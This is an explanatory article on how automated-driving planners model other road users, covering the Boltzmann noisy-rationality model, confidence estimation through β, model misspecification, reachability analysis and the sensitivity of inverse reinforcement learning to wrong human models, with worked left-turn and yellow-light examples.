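# Misspecified human models and confidence-aware prediction of road users

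## How a driving planner models other people

Confidence-aware prediction methods forecast what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do next and continually estimate how reliable the forecast is. Researchers have applied them to drones, wheeled robots and cars. The methods address a weakness in all forecasts of human behaviour, which rely on a model of the person that always leaves something out. A driver may be heading for a parking space that the software has no record of, or a pedestrian may step around a puddle that the sensors missed. If nothing in the model can describe what the person is doing, engineers call the model misspecified, and a plan that relies on it can be dangerous even when all its calculations are correct.

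### The planning loop

Automated driving software usually runs in a fixed order: perception, prediction, planning and control (*INTERACT*, 2026). Perception uses sensor data to estimate the positions and speeds of nearby objects. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. The planner then searches for a path that makes progress and stays clear of the predicted positions, and the controller converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers call the vehicle running this software the ego vehicle.

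The ego vehicle carries out only the beginning of each plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical planner of this kind, which computes a sequence of control commands, applies the first one, takes new measurements and then computes a new sequence.

A planner can recover from many prediction errors by replanning. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a small drone around a walking person. They accepted a somewhat optimistic estimate of collision risk, partly because the drone could change its plan as the risk rose. This reasoning holds only while the robot can still avoid a collision. A car halfway across an oncoming lane has few options left, so the forecast it made when entering the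 lane matters more than any later correction.

Many planners start from what a person is trying to do, because a goal helps predict braking and turning that haven't happened yet. A planner could instead use no model of people and assume that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. This works for a fraction of a second, but over several seconds it leads the planner to predict that a driver who is about to stop at a red light will be in the middle of the intersection.

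The main alternative is to learn the forecast from recorded traffic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Learned predictors can pick up cues that a simple goal model misses. However, the goal-based model in Lu, Bui and colleagues' *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) needs no recorded trajectories, only a few assumptions such as a list of possible destinations, and runs 125 times a second. A goal-based model also has a single number that controls how sharp its predictions are, and most of the work on confidence-aware prediction is about that number.

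### Reward, action value and the Boltzmann model

The model represents a person's goal as a reward, a score for each action the person might take. A driver's reward might subtract points for delay, hard braking and passing close to another car. This reward covers only one step, but people look further ahead, so the model uses the action value, Q(x, u). This is the total reward the person can expect from taking action u in situation x and then acting as well as possible.

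Fisac and colleagues used one of the simplest cases. Their walker loses reward in proportion to the distance walked and must end at a known goal, so Q is minus the sum of the next step's length and the distance left after it. For someone ten metres from the goal, a one-metre step straight towards it has a Q of −1 − 9 = −10, while a one-metre step straight away from it has a Q of −1 − 11 = −12.

People do not always take the best action, and the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, allows for this. It gives every available action some probability and gives better actions more:

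P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action u′ available to the person and makes the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β is zero or greater. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best action.

The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is exp(β × the difference in their Q), so adding a constant to every Q does not change the probabilities. For the walker, the difference in Q between a step towards the goal and a step away from it is 2. Fisac and colleagues tested two fixed settings of β. The step towards the goal is about 1.1 times as likely as the step away at β = 0.05, and roughly 485 million times as likely at β = 10.

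To look further ahead, the planner applies the formula again at each place the person might have reached and divides the probability of being there among the possible next positions. After a few repetitions it has a map of where the person may be at each future moment. The map is narrow and points towards the goal when β is large, and it spreads out as β gets smaller.

The older reading of β, as a rationality coefficient, treats it as a fact about the person, so a low β describes someone erratic. Fisac and colleagues proposed reading it as model confidence, a measure of how well the model fits this person's behavior at this moment. In their example, a person walks around a coffee spill that the robot does not know about. The detour is sensible and looks irrational only because the spill is missing from the model. On this reading, β should change with the situation, and a planner can estimate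 it from the actions it observes.

The name and meaning of the coefficient β vary between papers, so copying a value from one to another can cause errors. The formula comes from statistical physics, where a high temperature means disorder. A high β means order, so β is an inverse temperature, which is what Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) call it in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, call the same coefficient a "temperature parameter", although larger values in their formula make the person a better maximiser. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), β does behave as a temperature, since setting it to infinity makes every acceleration equally likely.

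Even where two papers agree on the direction, their β values may not be comparable. β and Q appear only as a product, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Lu and colleagues choose among β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, but their Q uses squared distances, so their 1.5 cannot be compared with the 10 that Fisac and colleagues use with plain distances.

### A left turn across traffic

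Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left at an intersection. The light has turned yellow, and one driver is approaching in the oncoming lane. (Kwon and colleagues use the same scene.) The planner's model assumes that the driver intends to stop and gives the driver three possible actions: braking (Q = 0), coasting (Q = −1), and accelerating (Q = −3).

At β = 1 the three exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.050. They add up to 1.418, and dividing each by that sum gives the middle column of probabilities below.

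| Driver's action | Q | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Coast | −1 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.047 |
| Accelerate | −3 | 0.28 | 0.035 | 0.0001 |

Fisac and colleagues let their drone follow a plan only if the predicted probability of a collision was no more than 1 percent. Suppose the ego vehicle follows the same rule, and that it can clear the lane if the driver brakes or coasts but will collide with the other car if the driver accelerates. The predicted risk of a collision if it turns is 28 percent at β = 0.1 and 3.5 percent at β = 1, so the ego vehicle waits in both cases. At β = 3 the risk is about one in 8,500, far below the limit, so it turns.

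The driver is the same in all three columns. At β = 3 the planner effectively ignores the possibility that the driver accelerates, because a risk that far below the limit doesn't affect its decision. The figure of 1 in 8,500 is the exponential of −9 divided by a number close to one, not a frequency observed in real drivers, so any error in the assumed rewards carries over to it. If this driver is in a hurry and the true Q of accelerating is −1 instead of −3, the probability at β = 3 is 4.5 percent, nearly 400 times higher.

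### Three ways for the model to be wrong

A planner usually keeps a list of a person's possible goals, such as stopping at the line, turning right or going straight on, with a probability for each. The full set of goals, rewards and roles that it can assign to a person is its hypothesis space, and its current probabilities over that set are its belief. Misspecification means that nothing in the hypothesis space describes what the person is doing.

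Keeping a belief over many hypotheses does not protect against this. Bobu and colleagues observe that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. After each observation, the planner rescales its probabilities to add up to one, so even if every hypothesis explains the observation badly, the least bad one can end up with nearly all the probability.

The most familiar error is a wrong reward or goal. Fisac and colleagues tested two versions with recorded walkers: the unseen coffee spill and a walk to a destination missing from the robot's list. On the road, the model may lack a rule or a sign. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) notes that reward functions often omit stop signs and crosswalks, and that wrong rewards produce confident but incorrect predictions.

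Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the company's own account to the US road safety regulator, describes a June 2022 crash in which its software predicted the wrong goal for another driver. A driverless Cruise car was turning left while another vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other driver left the lane, went straight on and struck the Cruise car's right rear. The crash would look much the same from outside whether the software had given going straight a low probability, which would be a wrong belief, or had not included it among the possible goals at all, which would be a misspecified hypothesis space.

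A planner may also be right about people's goals but wrong about how they choose. In the Boltzmann model, the best action is always the most likely one, and lowering β can at most make the others equally likely, so with two options the worse one never gets more than half the probability. Kwon and colleagues argue that people facing risk depart from this rule in a consistent direction. A driver may gamble on running a yellow light even though stopping has the higher expected reward. If most drivers do this, no value of β will predict the majority's choice.

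The last kind of error is about how the other person responds to the ego vehicle. Fisac and colleagues assumed no response, which is reasonable for a small drone indoors but less so for a car. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that most existing driving systems make a similar assumption by predicting other road users first and then fitting the ego vehicle's path around those predictions, a scheme known as "human leader". Mustafa and colleagues hold that such planners become excessively cautious in dense merges and unprotected left turns because they never predict that anyone will make room.

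The reverse scheme predicts how others will respond to each path the ego vehicle might take. This lets the vehicle claim space, but the same researchers warn that it can make driving too aggressive because the predictions tend to show other people giving way. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Other designs solve for everyone's movements together. *Driving is a Game* (2025) attributes overconfidence in these designs to the assumption that all drivers will comply with a common solution. The Q of −3 for accelerating in the left turn may already include a similar assumption, that the driver has seen the ego vehicle and wants to avoid it.

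One observed action rarely reveals which part of a planner's human model is wrong. An oncoming driver who accelerates may be late for a flight, gambling that the light won't change, or expecting the ego vehicle to wait. Each error needs a different fix. For example, adding goals to the model won't correct a wrong rule for how people choose actions.

### What is possible, whatever the person intends

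A planner can also do without probabilities and compute only what the other road user is able to do. The forward reachable set contains every state that another road user could occupy at a given future time under a stated set of allowed actions. For the oncoming driver, an engineer would take the car's present position and speed, allow everything from full braking to full throttle, and mark every place the car could be two seconds later. This calculation does not use β. If the ego vehicle is outside the marked area at that moment, the driver cannot hit it then unless they do something outside the allowed actions.

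Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that the reachable set grows with the time horizon, leaving the vehicle less space to use, until it behaves too cautiously or has no feasible plan left. This happens because the calculation ignores the ego vehicle's ability to watch the other driver and respond, so engineers keep the horizon short and recompute the set often.

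The backward reachable tube is computed backwards from the collision. It contains all joint states of the two road users from which the ego vehicle cannot guarantee avoiding a collision within a time horizon, whatever allowed actions the other takes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a wall at high speed, which may still be several metres away when no braking or steering can prevent the impact. In the left turn, the ego vehicle can be inside the tube while the oncoming car is still some way off, if neither stopping nor speeding up would reliably get the ego vehicle out of the way.

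The calculation lets the ego vehicle respond at every instant, so it rules out less of the road than avoiding the forward set does. Leung and colleagues call the result the backward reachable set. The word "tube", as used in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020), makes clear that a collision at any moment within the horizon counts. A planner uses the equations when it combines its predictions with this worst-case reasoning.

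Both constructions make assumptions about people, because both depend on the list of allowed actions. An engineer who assumed that drivers obey lane markings and speed limits would have excluded the behavior of the vehicle that hit the Cruise car.

### Collision and freezing

A planner's model of other people can be too confident or not confident enough. Overconfidence leads to collisions, as when the ego vehicle turns left because the model puts the chance that the other road user will accelerate at one in 8,500. Too little confidence makes the vehicle hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which the vehicle continually yields to every pedestrian and makes little or no progress.

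*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) simulated a wheeled robot in a crowded corridor and deliberately made its predictions of pedestrians either too certain or too uncertain. In the densest crowd, with the robot overconfident about its own position in both cases, the overconfident predictions gave an average collision risk of 0.09 percent per time step, but the robot was within collision distance of someone in 4.8 percent of steps. With the underconfident predictions, it was that close in 4.1 percent of steps. The robot also slowed down, though not to a standstill, and its average journey lengthened from 47 to 57 seconds.

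More uncertainty did not always make the robot safer. When the researchers also inflated the robot's uncertainty about its own position, its success rate in the same crowd dropped from 95 to 67 percent, and it drove faster. They attribute this to probability dilution, in which the predicted risk spread so thinly over the corridor that it fell below the planner's limit in places where people were walking.

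Researchers disagree about what causes freezing. Serfling and colleagues trace it to exaggerated uncertainty. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that robots freeze because their models leave out cooperation, the way people in a crowd make room for each other, and that uncertainty about individuals has little to do with it. Trautman's evidence includes 488 runs in a university dining hall, where a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The simulation shows that inflated uncertainty is enough to slow a robot down. This is compatible with Trautman's claim that a robot with excellent predictions of each person would still get stuck in a dense enough crowd. In the left turn, a well-chosen β can correct an overestimate of the risk from the oncoming driver, but in steady traffic the ego vehicle may also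 need a model of how drivers make room for a turning car.

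## Finding out how real people depart from the model

An engineer who builds a planner on the Boltzmann model needs to know how real drivers depart from it. Researchers have found several regular departures in how people weigh risk, how they keep to habits and what they notice. These departures make the planner's predictions wrong on the road. They can also make its rewards wrong, because engineers often use the same model to learn the rewards from recorded behaviour.

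### How people choose under risk

A driver who speeds up at a yellow light does not know whether it will turn red before they get through. In the Boltzmann model, the value of such a choice is its expected reward, which is the sum of each outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. People often choose differently. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, people tend to take a certain $100 over an 80 percent chance of $130, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average.

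To predict such choices, they adopted cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out in 1992. It replaces the actual rewards and probabilities with what the person perceives. The rewards change as follows:

v(R) = R^a if R ≥ 0, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^b if R < 0

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. Below 1, they flatten large amounts, so that the step from losing $400 to losing $500 feels smaller than the step from nothing to $100. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A second formula changes the probabilities:

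w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When g is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The value of g can differ between gains and losses. If an action has several possible gains or losses, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. Kwon and colleagues then rescale the weights to add up to one. The weighted sum of the perceived rewards replaces Q in the Boltzmann formula, which still includes β.

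Suppose a driver nears a yellow light that has a 5 percent chance of turning red. Running a red light costs a $500 ticket, and stopping always costs a $50 fee for arriving late. The table compares three versions of the model, with g = 0.7, λ = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Version | Value of accelerating | Value of stopping | Predicted chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −25 | −50 | 8% |
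| Weighted probabilities | −56 | −50 | 66% |
| Weighted probabilities and flattened losses (b = 0.9) | −30 | −34 | 41% |

Weighting the probabilities raises the perceived chance of a red light from 5 to 11 percent, enough to make most drivers stop. Flattening the losses makes the ticket feel about eight times as bad as the fee, rather than ten times as bad, and most drivers accelerate again. The theory can describe both cautious and risk-taking drivers, but a small change in one parameter can switch which behavior it predicts.

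Kwon and colleagues tested the model on 30 people recruited online, who imagined returning a rental car as the light ahead turned yellow. Driving on meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for the late return. The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 percent. Some questions stated this chance, some gave the record of earlier cars (19 red lights in 380) and some gave no figure. Participants had eight seconds to answer in one round and unlimited time in another.

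Most participants chose to stop in every condition, even at 5 percent, where accelerating was better on average. In separate questions with a large gap between the two expected rewards, they chose the better option 93 percent of the time, so they were not ignoring the payoffs.

The researchers fitted both models to the answers and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and actual choices, which is zero for a perfect match. The logarithm of this divergence averaged −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for the Boltzmann model, so the risk-aware model fitted better. Its advantage came from the 5 percent condition, and at 95 percent the two models did about equally well. The risk-aware model has more parameters, which usually improves the fit to the data used for fitting, but the Boltzmann model also cannot give the worse of two options a probability above one half,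 however much data it is fitted to.

The participants answered a survey rather than driving. They faced no real fine or collision, and having eight seconds to read a question is different from approaching an intersection at 40 mph. They also departed from the Boltzmann model in the safe direction. A planner relying on that model would have predicted that they would go through the light, and would have waited for cars that were about to stop. Kwon and colleagues had only simulated choices for the dangerous case, in which drivers accelerate when stopping is better. The risk-aware model fitted those choices better too, which shows that it can represent such drivers but not how common they are.

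Other experiments in the same work found that people sought risk in some choices and avoided it in others. In a maze game with 17 players, 12 chose a 5 percent chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average. In another choice, 15 of the 17 avoided a small risk of losing 10 points, even though the safer path was worth less. An engineer therefore cannot correct for risk by assuming that everybody is a little bolder or more cautious than the Boltzmann model predicts. The researchers also fitted each player's parameters on one maze and tested them on another, where the risk-aware model again predicted better.

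Later work has addressed some of the gaps. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) tested drivers in simulated emergencies. It used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. It adjusted the model to each driver's sensitivity to risk, and the adjusted model captured the drivers' decisions more precisely than three standard traffic models. Prospect theory remains in use, but the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists two continuing problems: the theory's parameters are hard to calibrate from driving data, and it models single decisions but not how choices develop over time.

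### When the list of options changes the prediction

The Boltzmann model divides probability among a list of actions, so its predictions depend on how the engineer wrote the list. In the left turn described earlier, the oncoming driver could brake (Q = 0), coast (Q = −1) or accelerate (Q = −3). At β = 2, the probability of accelerating is 0.2 percent, which is below the planner's 1 percent limit, so the ego vehicle turns. If another engineer models the same driver but replaces "accelerate" with five slightly different throttle settings, each with a Q of −3, their combined probability is 1.1 percent and the ego vehicle waits.

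Choice theorists call this the duplicates problem. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues argued in *LESS is More* (2020) that it is especially serious for predictions of movement. The Boltzmann model comes from theories of choice between distinct options, but a person or car can take a continuous range of paths, almost all of which have close neighbours.

The simplest case has two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right that are almost identical to the existing one lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. Changing β does not help, because routes with equal rewards get equal probabilities at every β.

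The LESS model (short for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) divides each path's usual weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a path, R is its total reward, and s is its similarity to each path ξ′ on the list, including itself. If the three right-hand routes have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the left-hand route, each right-hand route has a crowding of 3 and the left-hand route has a crowding of 1. The three right-hand routes together then have the weight of one route, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5. If the right-hand routes have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other, each has a crowding of 2 and the probability of going left is 0.4. The result depends on which features define similarity and on how quickly s falls with distance. The researchers estimate that rate from a sample of paths.

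An online experiment tested the prediction with a small grid map. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5 percent of them went left. Another group of 37 people saw one good route on the left and three on the right, and 41 percent went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model, adjusted for the first group's slight preference, predicted 23 percent, and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the observed choices. Neither model predicted that people would divide unevenly among the three right-hand routes.

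Crowding also affects what a robot learns from watching people. With the Boltzmann model, it learns too little from a path that resembles many good alternatives and too much from an unusual one. A recording of one car squeezing between two parked trucks could therefore strongly influence a learned driving reward. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm through household tasks. When the robot learned from a single demonstration and compared it with only a small sample of alternatives, LESS generally gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model was more consistent when all 12 demonstrations were pooled. The researchers could not tell which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

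### Habits and inattention

The Boltzmann model treats each departure from the best action as an independent random error, so once it has the person's reward and current position, their earlier actions don't change the forecast. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who has taken a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. If the planner already knows the goal and the length of each route, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route for the fifth day.

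Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of action probabilities, for every situation. Their formula has the same form as before:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. Because a policy ties together choices at different times, each observed action changes the forecast of later ones.

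Suppose, for example, that the planner gives a 20 percent probability to the policy of taking the long route and 80 percent to the policy of taking the short route, and assumes that the commuter departs from either policy on 5 percent of days. After the commuter takes the long route once, the predicted chance of the long route the next day rises to 79 percent, and after four days in a row it is about 95 percent. A Boltzmann model that starts at 20 percent stays there. Lowering β would raise the long route's probability, but only to 50 percent at most, and would make every other prediction about the commuter vaguer.

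Laidlaw and Dragan compared the models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on many other human games, although it had no human training data and adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. The policy distribution is harder to compute because there are far more policies than actions. Laidlaw and Dragan trained one neural network to generate a varied set of good policies, then trained another on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far.

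The method requires a known reward and a person who is close to optimal. In driving, it is also limited by observation time. The ego vehicle may follow the same car for several minutes and learn that its driver brakes late, but it sees an oncoming driver at an intersection for only a few seconds. For the oncoming driver, most of the benefit would have to come from the initial probabilities, which can account for habits common among local drivers.

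Inattention produces another kind of consistent error. A driver who has not noticed a cyclist may drive smoothly and purposefully, as if the cyclist were not there. In the left turn, if there is a 10 percent chance that the oncoming driver has not seen the ego vehicle, and half of such drivers accelerate, the risk is at least 5 percent, however low the model puts the risk from attentive drivers.

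*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans well but in a simplified version of the scene. The driver values each possible set of objects to attend to by the reward they would actually get from planning with only those objects in mind, minus one point per object. A bias term makes the driver more or less likely to notice particular kinds of objects. Inverse planning searches for the biases that make the observed driving most likely under this model.

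In their example, a car crosses a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and two patches of ice. It earns 100 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice it slips sideways with a probability of 0.4. A driver who notices everything avoids both patches. A driver with a moderate bias towards ignoring ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

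The researchers then checked whether a planner could explain such driving without modelling attention. They fitted a conventional model to 100 simulated trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, adjusting β, the rate of random actions, the weight on future rewards and a bonus for driving on ice. Even the best fit was poor. It produced noisier driving that sometimes failed to reach the destination, and it largely avoided a patch of ice that the simulated driver, unaware of it, had often crossed.

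Banerjee and colleagues also tried the method in ten traffic scenes from Waymo's public recordings, with 215 simulated drivers with different biases controlling one of the cars. The method recovered the biases reliably but needed at least 12 minutes of driving from each driver. It also assumed that what a driver notices stays fixed throughout a scene, whereas a real driver may look up at any moment. The researchers have not yet tested it on human drivers, so the result shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic, but not how well it describes people.

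### How a wrong human model produces a wrong reward

The predictions discussed so far take the person's reward as given. In practice, engineers often learn it from recorded behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that best explains what people did. This requires a model of how people choose actions based on their rewards, and errors in that model distort the learned reward.

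The yellow light shows how this can become dangerous. In the version with weighted probabilities, most drivers stop when the chance of red is 5 percent. Suppose an engineer fits the Boltzmann model to these drivers and knows about the $50 fee. The model can account for their stopping only if it assigns a ticket a cost above $1,000, since 5 percent of a smaller sum is less than $50. Suppose another driver will miss a flight worth $400 by stopping at a light with a 50 percent chance of turning red. For this driver, accelerating has a value of −250 and stopping −400, so accelerating is the likelier choice. With the ticket cost learned at the first light, the model puts accelerating below −500, so it overestimates the chance of stopping and predicts that the driver will probably stop.

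Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured such errors for a range of biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The planner picks the action a with the highest sum of the immediate reward r and the value of the next situation s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Each bias changes one part of the equation. An overoptimistic person has a distorted P, a loss-averse person has a distorted r, and a short-sighted person has a lower γ or plans only a few steps ahead. Replacing the maximum with a softer average gives the Boltzmann model.

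Researchers simulated people with each of several biases and tested how well a robot could infer their rewards. If the robot assumed the Boltzmann model when the person had a different bias, it often did worse than if it had never updated its initial beliefs. In one example, a person who can see only four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. The robot concludes that the person values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

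When the robot knew the bias, however, biased people were often easier to learn from than perfect planners. Chan and colleagues showed this with a simulated driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The driver's reward had one of four possible weights on keeping up speed, so a robot that learned nothing would give the true weight a probability of 25 percent. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the robot did no better than 25 percent, because the driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the robot typically gave the true weight a probability of 50 percent, because a short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged normally.

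Those driving results assumed that the robot knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned. In tests on small artificial problems, a robot that modeled the right kind of bias but the wrong amount still usually did better than one using the Boltzmann model. Including short-sightedness in the model may therefore help even when engineers cannot measure it precisely. But all the people in these experiments were simulated, and each had a single bias, whereas real drivers combine several.

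### How much error the reward can tolerate

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it does under certain conditions:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π*, π̃)]

The left side is the average squared distance between the learned reward weights θ̃ and the true weights θ*. The right side depends on the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour π* and the model's prediction π̃, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of 0.2 in the weights. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so the limit on the error itself falls by about 30 percent.

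The bound assumes that the data determine a unique best reward and that the model satisfies strong log-concavity. This second condition requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least an amount set by c as the reward weights change. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move for low and high values of a reward but not for values in between.

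Without these assumptions, the error can be very large. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they showed how to construct a hypothetical person who behaves as closely to the model as desired but whose learned reward is badly wrong. This person is more likely than the model predicts to take the exact actions in the recordings, and otherwise behaves almost as the model predicts. They think such a person is unlikely to exist, because someone who strongly favours one steering angle would normally also favour nearby angles.

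They also derived limits for particular biases, including one for a person whose discount factor differs from the model's. These limits can be very loose. With five possible actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500, which is far too high to guarantee anything useful about the reward. The limit does shrink in proportion to the gap between the two discount factors.

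Their experiments were more encouraging than the limits. They collected games from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate the players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the human model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the learned reward fell steadily. They found no case in which a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

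Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the Boltzmann model can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. If the engineer only needs the inferred reward to identify the best behaviour, the person can depart from the model in any way that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely. If the reward has to rank all possible behaviours correctly, the only tolerable error is a wrong β.

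A wrong β does little harm, since it only rescales the learned reward and does not change the predictions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling, and adds that if a person is mistaken about the goal, no number of further demonstrations will remove the bias.

The model does not allow for most of the departures described above. The survey participants who stopped at a 5 percent risk chose the worse option more often than the better one, and a commuter who always takes the longer route does too. An inattentive driver may choose the best action for the scene they perceive, which differs from the real one.

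Skalse and Abate also showed that the Boltzmann model is not robust to a wrong discount factor, γ. Different rewards can produce identical behaviour, and which ones do so depends on γ. For example, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be added to the reward for each move from situation s to situation s′, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to every situation. Over a whole trip, these additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting point. The driver's choices stay the same, so it is impossible to tell from the recordings whether the learned reward contains such an addition.

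The cancellation works only with the γ used to construct the addition. If the engineer assumes 0.9 and the driver's true discount factor is 0.8, a remainder of 0.1 × Φ stays at every step. If Φ is 100 at some point on the road, the learned reward may contain a hidden bonus of 10 for going there, and this bonus changes which route is best under the correct discount factor. Because Φ can be any size, even a tiny error in γ can have a large effect.

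A wrong model of the dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, causes a similar problem. Suppose the engineer believes that hard braking on a wet road ends in a skid 10 percent of the time. A reward of −10 for a skid and 0 for a clean stop then averages −1, the same as a reward of −1 for either outcome, so a driver who expects those odds behaves the same under both rewards. If skids really happen 30 percent of the time, the averages are −3 and −1, and the two rewards can lead to different choices.

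The 2023 analysis counted any difference in the best behaviour as a failure, and left open whether a small error in the discount factor γ might do only slight damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the damage using a distance between rewards that is zero only when both rank all behaviours in the same order. They concluded that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that the standard models are not robust to even slight errors in the discount factor or the dynamics.

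These results appear to contradict those of Hong and colleagues, but the two groups made different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assumed a unique best reward, which rules out hidden additions like Φ. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward. They also criticise the other group's measure of error, because two sets of rewards can be numerically close and still produce opposite rankings of behaviours. Their negative results may not hold when the range of possible rewards is narrow enough. For example, if only one kind of move earns a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm.

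For a driving planner, this favours a short list of reward terms with known meanings, such as delay, hard braking and distance from other cars, over a function that can take any shape. A short list leaves less room for hidden additions, but it is also more likely to lack the term that explains what a driver is doing. Reusing a learned reward in new conditions is also risky. Its predictions may be good on the road where the recordings were made but fail on a wet or icy one, because the ambiguity in the reward did not matter until the dynamics changed.

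### A richer model or a simple one with a monitor

An engineer who knows about these departures can build them into the human model. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the Boltzmann model and have the planner treat β as its confidence in that model, lowering β when people behave unexpectedly.

The main argument for a richer model is that adjusting β cannot account for some behaviour, such as a common gamble or a habit. Lowering β can also make the ego vehicle wait unnecessarily. A model that includes the right bias can make a sharp, correct prediction before the driver does anything unusual. A monitor must first detect unexpected behaviour, which may leave too little time to respond at an intersection.

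But every addition brings parameters that someone has to set. The risk-aware model adds as many as five, and also needs the rewards and probabilities that the driver faces. Kwon and colleagues warned that it could overfit when data are scarce. More data may not show which explanation is right, because different explanations can fit the same behaviour. For example, drivers who stop at a yellow light may fear a ticket or may overestimate the chance that the light will turn red. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both the reward and the person's way of choosing from a single set of data by preferring the simplest joint explanation. Game-theoretic driver models, which also represent how drivers respond to one another, add still more to estimate.

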